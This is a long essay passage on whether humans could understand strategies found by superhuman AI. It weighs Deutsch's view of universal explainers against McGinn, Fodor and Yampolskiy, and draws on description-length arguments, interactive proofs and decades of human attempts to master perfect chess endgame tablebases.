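Deutsch uses "explanation" to mean a conjecture about how the world is, from which the facts follow. In a review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist Howard Barnum (2012) writes that Deutsch thinks every regularity in nature has an explanation. If so, every strategy that reliably wins would have one too, though the argument doesn't limit how long that explanation might be.

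### Carrying out a program and understanding it

A computer is universal, or Turing-complete, if it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that human brains are universal in this sense. He argues that even if love or mathematical insight needs a special kind of brain tissue, as some people suspect, a device that computed the right signals could replace that tissue, because it communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals. He accepts that nobody can prove a human brain can be simulated until someone simulates one or has a design that provably works. The first premise is therefore an assumption, but anyone who expects a computer to become superintelligent already believes something close to it.

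The second premise is true if one ignores lifespan, but a person can carry out a program by hand without understanding it. Suppose a seven-year-old has two rows of black and white counters and a card of rules for building a third row from them, column by column. The rules are for adding binary numbers, with black for 1 and white for 0. A careful child will get every sum right without knowing that the rows are numbers. If both numbers were doubled, the child would have to work through the card again, while someone who understood the rules could add a white counter to the right end of the previous answer.

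The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with an imagined person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook but knows no Chinese. Some critics reply that the person, the rulebook and the paper together understand Chinese. Even if they do, the person still doesn't, and the universal claim is about what a person can understand.

Deutsch need not equate calculating with understanding, because he separates the brain's hardware from its software. The second premise then shows only that hardware is no obstacle. With enough added memory, a human brain could run the program of a mind that understood the strategy. But Deutsch says much the same about apes. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a fully human intellect, although installing it would take intricate changes to the neurons. An ape changed this way would not have learned quantum theory as a student does.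 Similarly, a human brain rewired to run a superintelligence's program would be an altered brain, which makes the universal claim trivial.

The reason people understand quantum theory and chimpanzees don't must therefore lie in their software, not in universal hardware. Deutsch's answer to Rees depends on whether the human program, unlike the chimpanzee's, can acquire every possible idea through ordinary learning.

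### Whether other minds could differ in kind

Alan Turing proved that one machine can imitate every other, so once a computer is universal, a better design can make it faster but can't widen the range of what it can compute. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) suggest in *The end of science?* that human thought may be like a universal computer, which fails only at tasks that need infinite resources, while other animals' minds may have rigid limits, as an adding machine does.

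Nobody has proved a similar theorem about understanding. In his book, Deutsch allows that there could be levels between general intelligence and universal explaining, but says he knows of no plausible argument for them. That isn't enough to support the third premise, which rules out higher levels in every possible mind.

A difference in memory can look like a difference in kind. For example, a device that can count only to seven can check whether brackets match when they are nested seven deep, but fails at eight. Yampolskiy points to a hierarchy of machines in which simpler ones can't recognise patterns that more complex ones can, and expects people to fail in the same way with some of a superintelligence's explanations. But if the device has a notebook to store its count, it can check brackets nested to any depth, so the bracket example supports Deutsch just as well. Yampolskiy concedes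 that, in theory, people with infinite time would be in the same class as a superintelligence.

Deutsch's comparison with Greek gods is less convincing, because something can have an explanation that a particular kind of mind can't grasp. For example, prime numbers aren't supernatural, even though dogs can't understand them.

Deutsch makes a better argument in the interview: anyone who calls something impossible should explain why. Mathematicians, for example, can prove that certain propositions are undecidable, meaning that they can be neither proved nor disproved from the accepted axioms. People who say that our brains may be too limited give no such explanation, and they could say the same about any unsolved problem. Deutsch adds that if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, people would be unable to make some predictions but could still understand the function's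 properties.

Rees was not persuaded. John Horgan's *Is science infinite?*, in Scientific American, quotes his later warning that science may reach the limits of what our brains can grasp. Rees thinks that efforts to understand very complex systems, such as the brain, may reach those limits first. He does not explain where the limits would come from, so he has not met Deutsch's demand. But Deutsch's claim covers every possible explanation, and it needs support too. He told Patel that it is a philosophical theory that no experiment could refute, and that he believes it because each particular claim that a problem is insoluble is a bad explanation. That is a good reason to keep trying to understand things, but it is weak evidence that people will always succeed.

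### Extending speed, memory and knowledge

Deutsch says if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to make their own thinking just as fast. Patel doubts that people could expand their speed and memory so easily. Existing tools mainly help with storage and calculation, not working memory.

People also do not have unlimited time. Deutsch accepts that death limits how many conversations two people can have, and that finding the shortest route through a large enough set of cities would take longer than the age of the universe. The universe may allow only a finite amount of computation, though he guesses that it has no such limit. The fourth premise is therefore false for actual people, and the conclusion can hold only if we ignore lifespan and perhaps working memory.

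Patel's main challenge to the theory of universal explainers drew on a national survey of adult literacy. He said that between 21 and 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level, where people can't perform basic tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence or adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing, and whether the theory is wrong if they can't.

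Deutsch answered that brain damage can put such tasks out of reach, but that when so many people struggle, the cause must be software, meaning the ideas and habits they have acquired. He compared them to a man who says he would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. When Deutsch's own relatives had to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. He added that wanting to learn may not be enough, because someone who thinks in terms of pride and fear rather than logic would have to learn much of another culture before learning quantum computing.

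Patel found it strange that people would choose to do worse on tests and take lower-paid jobs, exactly as if they had less cognitive ability. He also pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, which suggests that hardware matters. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that researchers can't control for everything. For example, the twins' scores might be similar because something about the twins led adults in both families to treat them equally well at around the age of four.

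Deutsch's explanation is hard to test because it fits almost any result. If an adult learns to read well, the software has changed, and if not, the adult may have lacked the motivation or the necessary background. A fair test would at least need adults who wanted to learn and had years of good teaching.

The universal claim requires only that somebody could grasp each explanation, so it would still be true if many people could never learn quantum computing. But Patel's question weakens Deutsch's argument for the claim. Deutsch accepts that a person with severe brain damage can't learn to read, so understanding some things requires a brain above a certain threshold. He therefore has to hold that a healthy brain is above every such threshold, including those for ideas that nobody has had yet.

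### The case for closed minds

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't produce an understanding of it. A monkey's mind, for example, is presumably closed to the idea of an electron. McGinn also imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. Such a mind might watch iron rust and wonder why, but it could never understand the reason because it couldn't form the idea of an atom.

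McGinn argues that human minds must work in some particular way, and he sees no guarantee that this way allows people to solve every problem they can state. People may be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity theory. The puzzle comes from the limits of the mind, not from anything supernatural in the world.

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, reached a similar conclusion, which he called epistemic boundedness. *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) sets out the argument from Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). It holds that every mind has some built-in structure, since things without any, such as bricks, don't learn. This structure limits which beliefs a mind can have, so some truths must lie beyond the human mind. The argument applies to any mind, including a superintelligent machine's. It doesn't show that the machine could think everything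 people can and more, or that any of its strategies would fall outside our limits.

*Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) describes an argument in which Thomas Nagel considers people who have the mental age of a nine-year-old all their lives and can't conceive of some things that other adults can. Nagel then imagines beings as far above us as we are above these people, who might be able to conceive of things that we never could. This comparison is closer than the one with chimpanzees, because a nine-year-old can speak and ask questions. Deutsch could reply that whatever stops these people from developing further is a defect that technology could repair, but the superior beings could say the same about a normal human brain.

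Edward objects that Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our reach but doesn't answer philosophers' reasons for rejecting that belief. Edward then gives his own example, which involves a chess strategy. A child who can play chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they demonstrate it on the board, but the child doesn't understand. Further tests show that the child can understand simpler cases but will never understand ones like this. The child already has every concept the explanation uses, such as a king and a move.

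The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, had asked McGinn for this kind of example. Dennett accepted that some things might be forever beyond human understanding, but he wanted to see a creature that clearly understood a question and could never understand the answer. He didn't think the monkey qualified, because it can't understand questions about electrons either and so isn't baffled by them. Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who holds a similar view about human limits, both say the brain can understand endlessly many sentences. Dennett asked why, if people can understand every sentence, they couldn't understand the ones that state the answers. Edward's example suggests a reply, since the child could understand each sentence of the explanation and still not see why the checkmate is forced.

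However, the example is imaginary, and Edward stipulates that the child will never understand. A real child might learn with practice or by working on paper. If the losing player has three possible replies at each of three turns, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 lines of play, and the child could confirm that the checkmate is forced by writing them all down and checking each one. To understand why it is forced, the child would also need to notice what the lines have in common, such as a king that can never leave the corner.

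McGinn's own example of closure is consciousness, but his reason for thinking we can't understand it doesn't easily apply to strategies. According to Vlerick, McGinn conjectures that people understand things by analysing them into simple elements that combine according to laws, as words combine according to grammar. He thinks consciousness can't be understood this way. But neural networks and chess games both consist of simple elements that combine according to exact rules. If a network's strategy is beyond human understanding, it is more likely because it has too many elements than because it has the wrong kind of structure.

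### Using ideas that nobody can picture

Vlerick replies to Fodor that limits on how people can think don't necessarily limit what they can think about. One creature might locate a point in space with a pair of coordinates, and another by dividing a grid into smaller and smaller squares. Even if the second creature could never understand coordinates, it could locate every point just as precisely. People might likewise understand a machine's strategy through concepts that the machine doesn't use. The example shows a gap in Fodor's argument, but not that every idea has a version people can grasp.

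Vlerick also objects to judging human limits by what an unaided brain can do. People can't fly by flapping their arms, but they can fly in aeroplanes. Tools can change how people think as well as how much they can calculate. The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute, but Einstein used mathematics to develop a theory in which they are neither.

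*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) distinguishes representational closure, where people could never produce a true theory of something, from psychological closure, where they could never grasp a theory intuitively. Physicists can use the equations of quantum mechanics to describe particles accurately, even if nobody can imagine what it is for a particle to be in two places at once. The paper argues that McGinn has at most shown psychological closure.

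People can understand such a theory, rather than just use it, if they know why its answers are right and can adapt it to new cases, even if they can't picture what it describes. Boudry and colleagues give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. Mathematicians may be unable to picture one, but they can work out that it has 2⁴ = 16 corners. Four edges meet at each corner and each edge joins two corners, so it has 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. They can use the same reasoning to work out that the five-dimensional version has 32 corners and 80 edges.

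By contrast, Vlerick describes a colour-blind man who learns which objects are red because his wife points them out. He can pick out those objects correctly, but he has to ask her about any new one. An external tool gives people understanding if they can then reason about new cases without it. If they have to go back to the tool for each answer, they can use its answers but don't gain that understanding.

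Quantum mechanics is harder to classify. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, Horgan argues that physicists accepted it because it works, not because it makes sense. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense on the many-worlds interpretation, in which a particle takes every path open to it, each in a different universe. Horgan replies that very few other physicists find this compelling. But Boudry and colleagues point out that experts often know what sort of result to expect before doing the detailed calculation, and can sense that a conclusion is wrong. These experts are doing more than just using the theory, although they still need the mathematics.

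Boudry and colleagues think progress in human understanding is more likely to get harder and harder than to become impossible. They say that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery must show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring people any closer to solving it. Nobody could realistically show that, so the lack of such a demonstration is little evidence against permanent mysteries. Boudry and colleagues also accept that there may eventually be theories nobody can grasp. Vlerick and Boudry similarly say that they have refuted McGinn's argument but have not shown that the human mind can understand everything.

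The case for tools also often relies on groups. Boudry and colleagues say that probably no single scientist understands every detail of how the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, was discovered, but that the scientific community does. This doesn't settle whether any one person could understand a superhuman strategy.

### Yampolskiy's unexplainable decisions

Yampolskiy argues that some decisions of superintelligent systems cannot be explained, even in principle. He defines unexplainability as the impossibility of giving an explanation that is both 100 percent accurate and comprehensible. A related idea, incomprehensibility, is the impossibility of any human completely understanding a 100 percent accurate explanation.

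Yampolskiy gives the example of a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to grant a mortgage. A list of all hundred facts and the network's weights would be accurate but not very useful. An explanation that mentioned only the two most important facts would be easy to understand, but Yampolskiy calls it inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them. He concludes that with billions of factors, an explanation must either simplify and lose accuracy or amount to a copy of the network.

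This shows that a complete explanation may be too complex to understand, but an incomplete explanation can still be accurate and adequate. Suppose the network refuses an applicant who has missed three loan payments. The bank runs the application again with one missed payment and everything else unchanged, and the network approves it. The bank can then truthfully tell the applicant that they would have got the loan if they had missed only one payment. This explanation mentions only one of the hundred facts, but it may be all the applicant needs. A regulator who wanted to know whether the network treated people fairly would need to know more.

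Yampolskiy's chess example also undermines his definition. He says that a superintelligent program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. That would be a good explanation of why the move is right, even if it left out the weights that led the program to choose it. The universal claim is mainly about why a decision is right rather than what produced it.

Yampolskiy's standard also rules out too much. He notes that people can't explain how they recognise faces and that an AI would have the same difficulty explaining its decisions to another AI. If an explanation has to include everything that contributed to a decision, people can hardly explain any of their own decisions either, so the standard doesn't identify a limit specific to superintelligence.

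He offers several further arguments:

- **Intelligence.** Yampolskiy predicts that concepts requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ compares people with one another. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 250 would be ten standard deviations above average, which about one person in 10²³ would reach. There are far too few people to give such a score any meaning, and an IQ score doesn't measure what someone could learn with unlimited time.
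- **Number of states.** A human mind has a finite number of possible states, so Yampolskiy argues that it could never fully understand a mind with many more. But people can understand things without considering every state. Cutting a pack of cards never changes which card follows which, if the top card counts as following the bottom one. Anyone can see why, and the reason holds even for a pack with more possible orders than a brain has states.
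- **Unprovable truths.** Yampolskiy compares decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But a truth that one set of axioms can't prove may be provable from another. Yampolskiy also admits that his comparison need not preserve what the decisions are about, so an unprovable conjecture needn't correspond to a strategy that works for no reason anyone could give.

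Yampolskiy's argument about complexity is stronger for a whole strategy than for a single decision. The statement about missed payments helps one applicant, but the next may need a different explanation, and understanding the network requires knowing how it treats all applicants. If a few principles cover nearly every case, people can learn them and accept some exceptions. But if almost every case needs its own reason, the full list could be as hard to understand as the network, even if each reason were short and true. Counting arguments prove that some functions have no short description, but they don't prove that any useful strategies are among those functions.

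## Strategies that have no short explanation

A counting argument proves that most possible policies have no short explanation in any language. Whether this matters for superhuman strategies depends on which policies training produces, how long people need to use an explanation, and whether the explanation has to be exact.

### Description length

The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a policy is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a string that repeats 01 a million times. A one-line program can produce all two million characters. For a record of two million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself.

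The choice of programming language has only a limited effect on a policy's description length, because a program can include a fixed-length translator from one language to another. No method can calculate the description length of every policy. Writing a program for a policy gives an upper bound on its description length, but a shorter program may exist.

An exact explanation must specify what the policy does in every situation. If a careful reader could work out every action from a text, so could a program that read the text the same way. An exact explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the policy's description length, unless it relies on what the reader already knows.

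### The counting argument

Suppose a policy specifies whether to brake or drive on, depending on whether the road is wet and whether the light is red. There are four possible situations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible policies. Only seven descriptions are shorter than three bits: the empty one, two of one bit and four of two bits. Each can describe at most one policy, so at least nine of the 16 policies need three bits or more.

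If a policy chooses between two actions in each of *N* situations, there are 2ᴺ possible policies, and a list of *N* bits can describe any of them. Rao (2025) notes in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that there are at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs of up to *k* bits. Fewer than one policy in 500 therefore has a description at least ten bits shorter than the full list.

With 30 yes-or-no features there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, situations, and listing a policy's choice in each one takes the same number of bits. A 300-page book with 2,000 characters per page and eight bits per character holds 4.8 million bits, so almost every such policy needs more than 220 books. The reader's prior knowledge doesn't change this, because each set of books can identify only one policy for a given reader.

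Someone who read a book a week would finish the books in a little over four years. Ten more features would bring the total to about 229,000 books and the reading time to 4,400 years, but the universal claim doesn't depend on lifespan. The books would also contain little more than a list of actions, which is a more serious problem. A reader who memorised them all could recall what the policy does in a new situation but couldn't work it out from an underlying reason.

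A typical policy has no short explanation even if the explanation is allowed some mistakes. Rao claims that almost every policy would need an explanation nearly as long as the full list, even one that could be wrong in up to a quarter of situations, but the proof only shows that it must be at least about 18 percent as long. For 30 features, that is still about 40 books. By the same reasoning, a single book could match a typical policy in at most about 54 percent of situations, while tossing a coin would match it in about half.

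### Policies that training finds

Yampolskiy, who relies on the counting argument, objects that an AI limited to decisions it knows it can explain would miss the best ones. But the counting argument doesn't show that the best decisions lack short explanations.

Training doesn't pick policies at random. In a random policy, you can't predict the action in one situation from the action in another, so no system could learn the policy from a sample. AlphaGo's value network learned from 30 million positions and could then evaluate positions it had never seen, which was possible only because Go positions have patterns.

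The size of a trained network also puts an upper limit on its policy's description length, because a program can contain all the weights. If a network with 10,000 16-bit weights computes a policy with 30 features, 160,000 bits plus a short program to run the network are enough to describe the policy. The weights would fill ten pages instead of 220 books.

The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained has about 270 million weights, which would fill 900 books if each weight took 16 bits. A table with just one bit for each legal chess position would be more than 10⁴⁰ times as long, based on the estimate of 10⁵⁰ positions that Van Emden and Vellino cite in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*.

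An explanation has to be short for people to use it, but a short description of a strategy may not explain it. AlphaZero's policy, for example, may have a much shorter description than its weights. AlphaZero learned only from its own games, so a program containing the rules of chess, the training method and the starting value for the random numbers could in theory reproduce its weights. That program might be no longer than a chapter, but reading it would not teach anyone how AlphaZero plays.

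Suzuki and Wang prove a lower limit that applies to trained systems. If the right outputs are complex and the AI predicts them well, then any exact explanation of its behaviour must be long. In simplified form, the result is

(how badly the AI predicts the right output) + (length of the exact explanation) ≥ (description length of the right output, given the input)

where all three quantities are averages in bits, and small correction terms are left out. The limit can be high when outputs are long, as with images. But stating a chess move takes only a few bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out a short explanation of a chess policy. Suzuki and Wang also accept that nobody can calculate the right-hand side for realistic tasks. They regard it as a hypothesis that tasks such as writing text are complex enough for the limit to matter.

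### What running time adds

A program that plays perfect chess can be short, because it only needs the rules and an instruction to search every line of play to the end. Van Emden and Vellino put such a program at roughly 10,000 bytes, or about five pages of text. People can understand it, but neither they nor any computer could finish the search. Anyone can look up the moves in a tablebase, but it contains no reasons for them. Donald Michie used the term "human window" for the range between these extremes, where people can both understand a program and carry it out.

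Nim has an exact strategy inside this window. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A perfect player writes the heap sizes in binary, one above another, and leaves an even number of 1s in every column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the rows are 011, 100 and 101, and only the middle column has an odd number of 1s. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, which makes every column even.

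The opponent's next move changes one row, which makes at least one column odd. The first player can always make the columns even again. When no counters are left, every column is even, so the first player takes the last counter. Fraenkel (2006) points out that nim games of moderate size have more possible moves than chess. A huge number of possibilities therefore doesn't make a strategy hard to explain.

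A game with simple rules may have no quick strategy. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) describes Linear Chess, in which two armies stand in a single row and fight only where they meet. The types of the two pieces at the border decide who wins each fight. The winning side then puts a new piece in the loser's place, chosen from a table of allowed replacements. No method can solve the game in less than exponential time.

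An algorithm takes exponential time if its number of steps grows like 2ⁿ as the problem size *n* increases, and polynomial time if the number grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. At *n* = 10, 2ⁿ is 1,024 and *n*³ is 1,000. At *n* = 100, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ and *n*³ is one million.

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who can force checkmate from an arbitrary chess position on an *n*-by-*n* board is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems that computers can solve in exponential time. Each side still has one king, but the numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens grow with the board (Demaine 2012, *Playing Games with Algorithms*). The hardest problems in this class provably need exponential time, so no polynomial-time method works for every position on every board. A general rule for perfect play that people could also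 use to identify winning positions would therefore be slow for some positions.

This theorem needs no unproved assumption. Many other results about hard problems assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which an AI system refuted in October 2026, so those results no longer have that support.

The theorem has little bearing on ordinary chess because it is about how difficulty grows as the board gets larger. An 8-by-8 board has a finite number of positions, so in theory we could look up the answer to any question about it in one enormous table in a fixed time. Demaine makes the same point about checkers, where Schaeffer and colleagues computed that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw. The hard positions in the theorem may also look nothing like those in real games.

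Ordinary chess also lets players claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A similar limit makes generalised checkers PSPACE-complete instead of EXPTIME-complete, and nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems need exponential time. The EXPTIME-completeness of generalised chess is weak evidence about the 8-by-8 board, though it is part of Fraenkel's argument that chess is unlikely to have an easy strategy.

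People can learn just as little about solving problems of practical size from a method that is fast for all sizes. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm behind the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Checking a claim that is too long to read

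In an interactive proof, a checker with limited time questions a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover convinces the checker of a true claim with probability at least two thirds, and no prover can convince it of a false claim with probability above one third. As with Blum's map of towns, more rounds reduce the risk of error.

Suppose a policy acts when at least one of two features is present. Let *x* and *y* each be 1 if the corresponding feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The formula *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy* then gives 1 when the policy acts and 0 when it doesn't. The policy acts in 3 of the 4 possible situations, but a machine reports that it acts in all 4.

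1. The checker asks for *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) as a formula in *x*. The true answer is *x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To support its claim, the machine needs values that add up to 4, so it answers 2*x* + 1.
2. The checker picks a random number for *x*, say 5. The machine's formula gives 11, so it must now defend the claim that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 11. The true total is 6.
3. The checker asks for *g*(5, *y*) as a formula in *y*. The true answer is 5 − 4*y*, but the machine needs values that add up to 11, so it answers 5 + *y*.
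4. The checker picks a random number for *y*, say 7, and calculates *g*(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23. The machine's formula gives 12, which exposes the lie.

Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so a false answer goes undetected in a round only if the checker happens to pick that point. With 30 features, the checker needs 30 random numbers and doesn't have to go through the billion situations. If they choose from about a trillion numbers and the formula contains no power above a cube, the chance of missing a false answer is less than one in ten billion.

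Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan used this kind of questioning for counting problems in December 1989. According to *Lecture Notes 22*, Adi Shamir extended the result 13 days later to all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, states that these are exactly the problems with interactive proofs.

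These problems include deciding who can win from a given position in Hex. Normally, one could test a claim that a position is won by playing it against a clever opponent. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, call it surprising that a checker with limited time can replace the clever opponent by asking random questions. The checker becomes confident that the position is won but doesn't learn why, or even which move to play.

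The method works only for claims that have an exact mathematical form. A machine couldn't use it to prove that a business plan will make money, because no formula determines how customers will behave. Some researchers have proposed extending the idea to claims like this by having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

### How many examples a learner needs

People who study a machine's games see examples of what its policy does, but not a description of the policy. The teaching dimension of a set of possible policies is the smallest number of well-chosen examples that is enough to single out any policy in the set.

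Suppose a learner knows that a policy brakes exactly when certain features are all present, but not which of 30 possible features they are. If there are three, a teacher can first show the policy braking when only those three are present, which shows that it requires no others. The teacher can then show three situations where the policy doesn't brake, each with one of the three features missing and everything else present. These four examples single out one policy from about a billion, and no policy of this kind needs more than 30 examples.

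Now suppose the policy is "never brake", but the learner suspects that it might brake in exactly one situation. Any situation the learner hasn't seen could be the exception, so the learner would need all 1.07 billion examples to rule it out. A policy that takes two words to describe can therefore be almost impossible to establish from examples.

The number of examples a learner needs depends on which policies they consider possible. A learner who assumes that braking requires all the relevant features will never arrive at a policy that brakes when any one of them is present. Chess players' fixed expectations could mislead them in the same way when they study a machine's games.

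### Exact and approximate explanations

The learner who suspects one exception could give up on certainty and conclude after a few examples that the policy never brakes. At worst, they would be wrong in one situation out of 1.07 billion. Many strategies may similarly have an exact explanation that is far too long and an approximate one that is short and nearly as useful.

Suppose a one-sentence rule matches a policy in about 99.9 percent of the 1.07 billion situations, and the million exceptions follow no pattern. An exact explanation has to include the exceptions, and even the most compact list of them would typically take about 11.5 million bits, or more than two books.

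A short rule that matches most of a policy's actions may still be weaker than the policy. The rule may play as well if it differs only in positions where two moves are almost equally good, but if it differs where the wrong move loses at once, an opponent can aim for those positions. The risk of a mistake also adds up over a game. A player with a 1 percent chance of making a losing mistake on each move has only about a two-in-three chance of getting through 40 moves without one.

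How much error is acceptable in an explanation depends on its purpose. Rao distinguishes average error from worst-case error, which matters when safety is critical. A chess student can benefit from a rule that fails occasionally, while an engineer checking whether a car will ever accelerate at a red light needs to know the exceptions. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete accuracy in most applications and explaining the parts of the system's behaviour that matter for its use.

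People can still understand a strategy from an approximate explanation if they learn why the strategy usually works and where the explanation stops being reliable. Chess endgames are good for testing how much of a strategy's strength a short rule can keep, because researchers can use a tablebase to find every position where following the rule means playing a losing move.

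## What years of study of perfect chess endgames achieved

In the endgames that a tablebase covers, the machine's strategy is perfect and anyone can inspect all of it. But the tablebase doesn't include reasons for its moves, so people have had to work them out themselves. Some of the world's best players have tried since the late 1970s, and their success has varied greatly from one endgame to another.

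### Building a tablebase backwards from checkmate

Ken Thompson, the computer scientist behind the Unix operating system, made one of the first tablebases at Bell Laboratories. It covers king and queen against king and rook. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, describes the method as Thompson explained it to him. With White holding the queen, it goes like this:

1. The computer generates every legal position with these four pieces, about 1.9 million in all, and marks with a 0 each one where Black is in checkmate.
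2. From every position marked 0, it takes back one White move in all possible ways and marks the resulting positions with a 1. In these, White can give checkmate at once.
3. From every position marked 1, it takes back one Black move. It marks the resulting position with a 2 only if every legal Black move leads to a marked position, since otherwise Black could escape.
4. It continues in the same way with 3, 4 and so on until there is nothing left to mark.

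The marks count half-moves, each of which is one move by one side. Suppose Black is to move and has three legal moves, which lead to positions marked 1, 3 and 5. Black's best defence is the 5, so the current position gets a 6. If White is to move and can reach a position marked 6 or one marked 8, White chooses the 6, and the current position gets a 7. White can therefore lower the mark at every turn and Black cannot stop it from reaching 0, which is why the strategy is provably perfect.

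The calculation took half a day and marked more than 1.7 million positions. The highest mark was 61, so White never needs more than 31 moves.

Each extra piece makes the table much larger. There are 64⁵, or about 1.07 billion, ways to put five pieces on the board if they may share squares. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) explains how symmetry reduces this number. If rotations and reflections of the board count as the same position, there are only 462 different placements of the two kings. For a queen against two bishops on opposite colours, that gives 462 × 64 × 32 × 32, or about 30 million positions. Programmers have since completed the tables for all endings with up to seven pieces, a total of 500 trillion positions according to Friedel.

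A programming error could still put wrong entries in a table. The only check Michie and Hayes-Michie knew of was to build a second table from scratch and compare the two.

With a reliable table, researchers can grade every move a person makes. Niblett (1982), in *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, calls a strategy correct if it never leads to a worse result than the starting position allows, and optimal if it also wins as quickly as possible. He found that human play is almost always suboptimal even in simple endings, and often incorrect.

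### Queen against rook

Chess masters believed they knew how to win with a queen against a rook. At a computing congress in Toronto in 1977, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, tried to do so against Thompson's table. According to an account by Donald Michie that van Emden and Vellino quote, both failed despite many attempts. They then wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, but Thompson could not explain them, and his program contained only a list of positions and moves.

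Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several-time United States champion, failed too. Friedel reports that Browne started from one of the two positions where a perfect player needs the full 31 moves. DavidMMIX writes in *Browne v Belle* that the game stopped after 45 moves, when Browne accepted that the 50-move rule would make it a draw.

In a second game against the table, Browne won in 50 moves. DavidMMIX dates that win to 1978, while *(Game-)tree searcher search* puts his earlier failure in 1977. The last 16 moves of the win rely on repeated zugzwang, a situation in which a player would be safe if they could pass but must make a move that damages their position. Chess players knew the concept long before computers, but Browne had to learn to use it repeatedly against a defence that no human opponent had shown him. One win does not establish that he could have won from every starting position.

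Garry Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov, both world champions, also failed to beat the table in a hurried attempt in a tournament press room. Peter Leko, already a strong player at 14, was staying at Friedel's house when he said he could of course win with the queen. He lost his advantage against the computer that evening, but worked out the winning strategy in his head that night, in bed in the dark. At breakfast he announced that he had found it, and he then played it without a mistake.

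Leko's success is good evidence that a person can understand and replicate this strategy without anyone explaining it. The computer served only as an opponent that defended perfectly. But Friedel doesn't describe the method Leko found or say how many positions he won. Few people have Leko's talent, and the ending has only four pieces.

### Two bishops against a knight

John Roycroft, who edited the endgame magazine *EG*, made a more systematic attempt. He had already claimed to have mastered the winning side of rook against knight, an ending nobody fully understood before a table for it existed. Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett tested him against the table, and he played every move perfectly.

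For his next attempt, Roycroft chose two bishops against a knight because he thought the ending too complex for an unaided specialist to master. Players had long assumed that the bishops could not generally win. At Roycroft's suggestion, Thompson computed the table for this ending, which showed in 1983 that they nearly always can if one ignores the 50-move rule.

Michie and Hayes-Michie reproduce Roycroft's account of one of the longest wins, which he divided into five phases. White begins by freeing a trapped king or bishop, which can take a dozen moves. Over about 14 more moves, White forces Black out of the centre and into a defensive formation known since 1851, with the knight next to a corner square and the king beside it. White then needs about eight moves to reach one of only four positions that drive the black king out for good. The fourth phase lasts more than 20 moves, and the fifth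 takes about 12 and wins the knight.

Roycroft could clearly state White's goal in most of these phases, but he called the fourth complex and fluid and wrote that its moves were "not to be found in any textbook". Black keeps trying to rebuild the formation, often seems about to succeed, and eventually ends up at the edge of the board. A player who read this description would still not know which move to make.

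When researchers tested Roycroft against the table, he had not mastered the whole ending, though Michie and Hayes-Michie credit him with at least partial mastery. His result counts against the idea that an expert can master any strategy for which a perfect opponent and a record of perfect play exist. It is weaker evidence that some strategies are beyond human mastery, because Roycroft had very little access to the table while preparing and nobody explained the strategy to him. More time with the table or a good teacher might have helped.

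### Queen against two bishops

Michie and Hayes-Michie then turned to an ending they considered even harder. They sent 13 chess masters a 71-move win with a queen against two bishops, the longest possible with perfect play, and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied, and all three asked to remain anonymous.

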